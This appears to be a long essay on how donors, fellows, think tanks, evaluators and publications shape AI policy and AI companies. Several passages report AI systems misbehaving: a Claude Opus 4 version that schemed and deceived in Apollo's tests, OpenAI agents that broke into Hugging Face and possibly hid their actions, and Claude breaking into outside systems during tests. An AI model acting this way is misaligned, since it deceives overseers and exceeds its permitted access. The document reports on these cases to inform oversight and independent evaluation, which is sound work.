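The John M. Olin Foundation helped pay for the judges' training and also funded law and economics broadly. It gave Manne's centre $100,000 in 1974, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. It gave far more to universities. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* puts the total at about $50 million for work within law schools and another $20 million for individual research and special programmes. The foundation started with the most prestigious schools, expecting the others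 to copy them, and they did, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*.

Olin had little control over how those schools spent its money. The political scientist Steven Teles found that Olin's officers were content with this, because they thought economics was more conservative than most of what law schools taught, so almost any spending on it would help their cause. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics at Yale* discusses his history of the conservative legal movement.

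Each strategy affected the other. In a passage reposted on The Mail Archive, Teles argues that the judges' courses mattered largely because they made the field respectable, since ideas that federal judges took seriously could not be crazy. Butler thinks applications for the courses fell in the late 1980s partly because younger judges had already studied the subject at university.

There is some evidence on which strategy did more. *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court* (Cao 2020) measured economic reasoning in trial-court opinions from 1932 to 2016. Judges from law schools with a strong tradition in law and economics used more of it. In regulatory cases, judges who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure ruled for business 12.9 percentage points more often. Cao found no significant effect of the Manne course, but the test was too weak to rule one out. Ash and colleagues, however,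 found that trial judges used more economics language after attending.

The law-school result is a correlation, and students with free-market views may have preferred schools that shared them. Influencing judges through law schools is also slow. Someone who started law school in 1980 would rarely have become a federal judge before about 2000, so a donor who expects transformative AI within five years could copy the judges' course but not the professorships.

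### What a former boss is worth

Some advisers later become lobbyists, and their income can be used to estimate the value of personal ties. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, measured how the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of law-making stays the same when the senator leaves, so a sudden fall in revenue shows what clients had been paying for the connection. Revenue fell immediately by 24%, or about $177,000 a year. The fall was long-lasting, and larger if the senator was senior.

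Former aides' revenue was not already declining before their senators left office, which suggests that the senators' fading influence does not explain the drop. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) adds that the drop also appears in a small sample of unexpected departures.

Revenue measures what clients will pay for access, which doesn't show that a senator voted differently, and clients may overestimate what they are buying. For a funder, the 76% of revenue that remained is as informative as the 24% that was lost, because it presumably reflects expertise and other contacts that an adviser can take to the next job. A programme that places many people in many offices is therefore much safer than one that relies on a single well-placed contact.

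### Horizon fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places people with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The office gets a specialist without having to fund the salary. Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) that Open Philanthropy was financing Horizon's AI fellows, and that critics thought the fellows were pushing fears of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda. The critics complained that this drew attention away from bias, privacy and lost jobs, and that it suited leading AI companies with ties to the same network. A summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, put the number of fellows at more than a dozen.

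The fellows' placements and funding are documented, but the claim that they redirected policy is inferred from those facts. Testing it would require drafts, or an account from the offices of what they would have done without a fellow. Advisers' work is confidential, so the lack of such evidence doesn't show that the fellows had no influence. They probably had some effect, because an office's only AI specialist will answer most of its questions about AI.

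Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's recommendation, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is the best reason to expect the work to outlast a change of government, because former fellows can work for somebody else if a new president replaces an agency's political staff or a senator loses an election. Like MATS's placement figures, though, this one doesn't show how many people would have taken such jobs anyway.

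### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND was more directly involved in policy. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the White House before he took over the think tank in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend as he chose, and he used it to start a research fund and a technology policy training programme. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023.

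On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to report to the government on their security and safety tests. RAND had helped draft the order. Matheny acknowledged this days before the signing, according to a hostile letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. A RAND spokesperson described a narrower role, saying RAND had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions.

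Anything beyond that is contested. Politico reported a larger role for RAND, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) repeated its account. Critics noticed that the reporting rules resembled Open Philanthropy's priorities, but that could also be because RAND and the foundation drew on the same small group of specialists. The October gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting, although the earlier one could have.

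An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative website, argued that RAND had gone from giving technical help to running an "influence operation", because it was the first to recommend key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own plans. Officials could have rejected RAND's recommendations, but the researcher had a point, because a first draft determines what everyone else argues about.

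President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so its reporting rules lasted less than fifteen months. Parts of the effort survived. The order had applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and California used the same threshold in its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53. It isn't publicly known whether RAND proposed that number. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

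RAND's own programmes also continued. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift of $6 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* adds $2.5 million in May 2025, four months after the revocation, partly for the training programme. Together with the two earlier gifts, these total at least $24.5 million. The money mostly developed people and research, which a president cannot revoke.

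### Britain's AI taskforce

The British government went further and put specialists in charge. In the spring of 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". He reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, joined the advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

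The influence is easy to document here because these people held public posts and built a public body. Several members had ties to effective altruism, and journalists inferred that the movement's donors had steered British policy, but the ties mainly show where a government in a hurry could find people who understood the subject. Grants had helped create that pool of people, but Sunak's office decided to draw on it, and the government already knew from Hogarth's essay what kind of chair it was getting.

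Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, dropping bias and free speech. The institute survived a change of government, unlike Biden's order, partly because it has staff, a budget and departments that depend on its work, which make it harder to cancel than an order that a new leader can revoke with a signature. It was also partly luck, since Labour had promised binding rules on powerful AI and Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. The institute has never had the power to stop a company from releasing a model, and Labour has not enacted the rules it promised.

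### Private money and public decisions

One objection to a foundation paying a senator's adviser is that voters cannot remove the foundation as they can the senator. This objection applies even if the advice is good, and political opponents of AI safety funders later based a campaign on it.

The programmes reply that they are open about their work and independent of their donors. Horizon publishes the names of its fellows and says that host offices choose which fellows to take and direct their work. RAND's spokesperson said the organisation's role is to do research and share the results with policymakers. These are reasonable answers to the charge that donors give orders. They are weaker answers to the concern about selection, because a funder can influence policy without giving orders by choosing people who already share its views.

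A balanced list of teachers or fellows proves little about the balance of the advice. Manne's courses were open to any federal judge who applied early enough, and the teachers included famous liberals. But George Priest, who taught regularly on the programme, said Manne confined the liberals to safe topics: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Samuelson, for example, spent part of his time on personal investments.

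After the *Washington Post* reported in January 1980 that corporations were paying for the seminars, the judges' ethics committee produced a workable rule. It treated free attendance as a gift, which judges could accept if other applicants got the same terms, but they had to report its value. They could not attend if the sponsor or source of funding was involved, or likely to be involved, in litigation related to what the seminar taught. Manne also promised to pay the direct costs from foundation grants and to use corporate money for overheads and other programmes. Butler calls this an accounting change, which is about right, because corporate money spent on overheads frees foundation money for the seminars' direct costs.

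A similar rule for AI would require every office to disclose who pays its advisers and keep them away from matters in which the payer has a financial stake. Sending fellows home would not make congressional offices neutral, because the offices would still need to understand AI, and the people readiest to explain it are lobbyists for companies that are no more accountable to voters than foundations are. Public funding would answer the objection better. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it cut the funding in 1995, and a similar office could employ the same specialists without a private donor choosing them.

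## Contracts, conditional grants and board seats

An adviser on a senator's staff sees only what the office chooses to share. A formal agreement can specify in advance which models and records an outsider may examine, what question they must answer and whether the other side must respond. This matters most at AI companies, which keep nearly all the evidence about their strongest models to themselves.

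In return, the company usually asks the outsider to keep its secrets and stick to the agreed question. Where no law requires an outside check, a company that disliked the results of the first agreement can also decline to sign a second.

### Who pays and who sees what

Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic included the advice in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and released a later version. Anthropic's own testers had seen similar behaviour, so the company might have fixed the problem without Apollo, but the public would then have had only Anthropic's account of how bad it was.

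METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that assesses how dangerous advanced models are. In September 2026, it published a routine check on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which built the model. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text.

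METR did this work unpaid. Its standard policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of a company's models. It relies on donors and reported its progress to them in June (METR, 2026). Redwood Research and Apollo have also relied on grants. Donations remove the temptation to please a paying client, but some donors' wealth rises with AI companies' valuations.

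Commercial evaluators are now entering the field with far more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their combined investment would be about $400 million a year, roughly what Coefficient gave to all of AI safety in 2025. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

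### The inquiry at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

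The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the other. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether the planned repairs would work. METR had earlier argued that a full investigation should also trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

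OpenAI originally offered METR two days. In its drafts, METR pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill them. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and finished with about 1,300. They also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. This is a good example of a company responding to criticism before publication, but OpenAI appears to have done it by choice.

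The team depended on OpenAI in other ways. It could not search the company's systems directly or question the main model involved. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse it. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

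OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

METR also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but inspectors with a legal right of access would have had much less reason to worry about being invited back.

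According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that summer on its latest models intended for release. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

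OpenAI attributes these changes to the break-in and to the abilities of its next model. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the outsiders only with informing OpenAI's analysis. The agreed scope did not include repairs, so the inquiry probably added more to public knowledge than to OpenAI's safeguards.

### Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR gave its opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

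The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The public learned something useful from their confidential access, even though the reviewers could not share the examples.

The review's terms were poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from that one document, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because outsiders wouldn't know if a company had blocked one.

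There is little evidence that this review changed anything at Anthropic. The company's biggest change came five days before the review was published, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic may have seen a draft of the criticism by then, but its announcement refers to a promise its chief executive made in September and to the accord AI companies signed at the White House.

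Earlier work with METR produced clearer responses. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR (2026) published an updated review in May that anticipated them.

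The agreement to share records also helped Anthropic find an incident it had overlooked. In July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

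Under the new arrangement, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that Anthropic has given up its veto over publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

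METR published its first results from deeper access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is a more specific challenge than the October review made, but the two reviews covered different risks, so deeper access may not explain the difference.

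METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers got METR's conclusions without most of that evidence. The study also describes a right to redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier, though an older contract may have applied.

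| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Company's test scores and answers, one interview, ten business days of testing | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Inquiry at OpenAI (July–August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
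| Review of misalignment risk at Anthropic (October) | The internal Risk Report | Could redact or veto |
| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic (November) | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Some critics think that better access wouldn't solve the main problem. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has criticised both Anthropic reports, which is fairly good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw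 whatever authority it has given METR, and this objection is harder to answer.

### What happened when polluters could not pick their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies lose control over who audits them. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

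*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that the system was failing anyway. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements and reported a number just below the legal limit.

The researchers worked with the regulator to reform the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned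 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories audited under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions the most.

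Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or repeat measurements. This matters for METR, which has adopted only part of the package. METR refuses fees, which removes one reason to please a company, but the company still chooses its evaluator and decides whether to invite it back. The experiment didn't test whether honest reporting in Gujarat would have survived if the factories had kept that choice.

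Two new audit requirements for AI, the White House's December deadline and an Illinois law, could repeat the old Gujarat system. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois act as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. If "independent" means only that auditors own no shares in the company, developers can look for a lenient auditor.

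Illinois has about a year to avoid this. The state could charge developers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and assign an auditor to each developer itself. A second team could then repeat some of the tests. Donors could fund a similar arrangement sooner for companies willing to accept whichever evaluator they were assigned, although the least trustworthy companies would be the most likely to refuse.

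Random rechecks would be less effective in AI, however. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, the chance that an engineer would repeat at least one was about 89% (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). An AI developer has one audit a year, so rechecking a fifth of audits would reach each developer about once every five years. Repeating part of every audit would be better.

Some findings are also harder to repeat than others. A second team can check whether a company's monitoring was switched on or whether a model still helps with weapons questions, but it can't measure whether a model secretly has the wrong goals. There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them know each other, so random assignment would do less to make auditors independent of the companies.

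Somebody also has to act on accurate reports. Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or cut off its electricity. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which is probably why those factories cut their emissions the most. An AI audit that leads to no penalty would have less effect, though it might still have some through bad publicity.

### A contract with the State Department

Governments also sign contracts for advice. In November 2022 the US State Department gave Gladstone AI, a four-person company, a $250,000 contract to assess the national-security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone's team spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Its report, *Defense in Depth*, came out in March 2024 and recommended that Congress ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power and create an agency to license less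 powerful ones.

*Time* magazine covered the report as a government-commissioned warning of a threat to human survival, which gave four people a much larger audience than they could have reached alone. But the report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban, and Congress has not passed anything like it since.

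Gladstone's contract had limited effect partly because its client, the State Department, conducts foreign policy and has no power to license American AI companies. Only Congress could carry out Gladstone's main recommendations. RAND got further with President Biden's executive order because its recommendations went to the people drafting it. Gladstone's contract was good value at $250,000 because it gave the company official standing and gave busy people a reason to answer its questions, but it did not oblige anyone to act.

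### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

A funder can also ask for formal power in return for a grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In its public account of the grant, the foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it help shape how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

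Open Philanthropy already had close ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Such ties make it easier to get a board seat, but a board member may then have to oppose friends, which is harder than opposing strangers.

The foundation soon lost any leverage the grant had given it. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, more than 400 times the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year. She did not represent the foundation, so its formal role had ended before the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023.

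That board had unusually strong formal powers. It controlled the whole company, owed its duty to OpenAI's mission instead of its investors, and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

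The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not keep the company running if its staff and largest investor preferred him. They might have fared better if they had first published their evidence, secured a successor whom the staff trusted or sounded out Microsoft, though any of these would have risked warning Altman. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who also lost her seat, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

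The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop dangerous work, because a law firm hired by the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. A board that halted a model's release after a damning safety test might get more support from staff, especially if it left the chief executive in place. But employees would still own shares whose value depended on the release.

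The effect of the $30 million is hard to judge. Karnofsky may have influenced OpenAI's early decisions in ways that outsiders can't see, but the grant may also have lent safety credentials to a company whose products accelerated the race to build powerful AI. A board seat did not guarantee good information. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The METR employees now working in Anthropic's offices may see more of that company than OpenAI's directors saw of theirs, although they cannot dismiss anyone.

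## Publications written to change decisions

METR needed OpenAI's consent to read the company's transcripts, whereas writers can publish without anyone's consent. However, no minister or company head has to read what they write or respond to it. A text can change a decision only if someone with power over that decision, or someone they listen to, reads the text or hears about it. That person must then believe it, find something in it that they can do, and do it while the choice is still open. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, one text in sixteen would change a decision, but for most texts the first step alone is far less likely than that.

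Researchers have measured parts of this sequence in Brazilian town halls, at development banks and in American cities. None of their experiments were about AI, and they mostly tested actions much easier than regulating a powerful industry.

### Mayors who heard about a letter

In October and November 2016, Brazilian mayors about to start a new term went to Brasília for a training convention. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 of them and invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local instructor explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, said how large the effect was in earlier studies and showed an example letter. The mayors also got a short printed brief.

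Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. They were younger and better educated than the others, so comparing them with the mayors who stayed away would have been misleading. The researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and then scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance:

effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not invited) ÷ (attendance if invited − attendance if not invited)

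When the researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Because not every invited mayor attended, an invitation raised it by only about 4 points. By that estimate, about 34 more municipalities used reminders because roughly 334 mayors attended. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points.

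Tax officials had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, and their answers led to the same estimate, though with more noise. Their beliefs about how well the letters work had also become more accurate, so the information had evidently spread beyond the mayors who heard the talk.

Still, conditions were close to ideal for research to have an effect. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the invitation came from a municipal association that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. The timing probably helped too, because the mayors had not yet settled into their routines, but the study included no mid-term mayors for comparison.

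### How officials weigh evidence

There is a standard rule for how far new evidence should move someone's belief:

new belief = old belief + k × (evidence − old belief), where k = V<sub>old</sub> ÷ (V<sub>old</sub> + V<sub>evidence</sub>)

V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points, and a study finds 5. If the official's guess and the study are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new belief should be 4, but a noisier study should change the belief less.

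*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how closely people follow this rule. The researchers surveyed 400 people, mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, generally programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how likely various effects of a programme were, saw invented study results and then estimated again. The researchers randomly made the results better or worse than each person had expected, and varied how precise they looked.

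Participants responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together, these biases could make them expect a programme to work almost 10% better than the rule implies, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. They came closer to the rule when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they were more optimistic and confident at the start, despite knowing less about the programmes.

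The Brazilian team found a similar weakness in a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials. If two studies differ only in size, the weight officials give them, measured as k ÷ (1 − k), should rise in proportion to the number of participants. A Colombian study of early childhood programmes was 10.9 times as large as a Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs at all.

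It is unclear how far the preference for good news applies to texts about AI risk, because a warning is bad news. *How people update beliefs about climate change* found that people who already believed strongly in man-made warming and favoured an international agreement responded far more to unexpected bad news than to good. If AI is similar, a frightening report may mostly influence readers who were already worried. A writer trying to reach sceptics might do better with evidence that a particular safeguard works, which they can take as good news.

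### Cities that ignored their own results

Officials may not act on good evidence even when they understand it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a behavioural-science team between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a new or reworded letter or email, for example to get people to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, but the cities later used the tested message in only 27% of cases.

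| Trials | Number | Later adopted |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, or a negative one | 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect that could be chance | 24 | 25% |
| Positive, statistically significant effect | 33 | 30% |
| Message was new | 52 | 12% |
| Message changed one the city already sent | 21 | 67% |

According to a 2024 policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, experts expected cities to adopt 47% of the messages that had a significant positive effect. They also expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, but the actual advantage was 55.

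DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia. An existing letter goes out every month whether or not anyone thinks about it, so changing its wording is easy, but a new letter goes out only if somebody decides to send it. The gap was just as wide for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Staff had not forgotten the results either, since 14 of the 15 who mentioned them remembered them correctly. When asked what would help, city employees rated priority from their leaders above money or staffing, and stronger evidence among the least useful. The cities did not choose at random which trials used existing letters, so other differences may explain part of the gap, but the gap also appears between trials in the same city.

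This gives writers on AI safety a reason to propose changes to existing practices. A company that tests every model before release can add one more test fairly easily. When California wrote its AI law, it could reuse the computing threshold from President Biden's executive order. A proposal for a new licensing agency has no existing routine to fit into, however good the evidence. Some dangers may still need a new agency, but its supporters should expect to need much more than a persuasive report.

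### "AI 2027" and the vice president

On 3 April 2025, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race and humanity loses control. In the other, the leading American company slows down in time. The group stressed that it was trying to predict the future, not recommend a course of action.

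The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario for his podcast on 15 May (Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Six days later he published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, recorded in Rome (Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance said he was worried about these dangers and had read Kokotajlo's paper, though he had not heard the podcast. Authors can rarely show that a text reached someone so powerful within seven weeks of publication.

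Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He also hoped the new pope would provide moral leadership on AI. He treated a pause as an open question, which is encouraging, but he did not commit to anything.

Vance's earlier position suggests that little changed. In February 2025, before the scenario appeared, he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025). That July the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Vance dismissed fears of a "Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, but warned that powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). On 1 December he warned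 that AI could create extreme inequality and turn Americans into "wage slaves", according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"*, 2026).

There is no public evidence that the scenario changed anything Vance did, though he may have argued for caution in private. His best-known later comments concern risks that the scenario did not emphasise. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking would become policy.

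One reason may be that Vance found nothing in the text to act on. A vice president who accepted every word would still have had to work out what to ask of China and how to check that China complied. In July 2026 the group tried to fill this gap with a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public, and its supplements cover verifying a deal and detecting secret projects. That gives officials something to do, but the first step is an agreement between two rivals, which is very far from any existing routine.

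The title of the first scenario also caused trouble. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. This matters because people who only hear about a text may know little more than its title. The forecast itself has held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this figure to about 75% in July 2026. At the 75% pace, events that the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 43 months, in late 2028. A reader who relies on the title might conclude in January 2028 that the whole warning was false.

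### METR's chart

METR's best-known publication is a chart, which it released in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers gave AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long skilled people took to do the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

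Here t is the time a person needs and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chart shows h, the "time horizon", which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at roughly an hour for the best model. Three more doublings, over 21 months, would bring it to an eight-hour workday in late 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has been a good guide.

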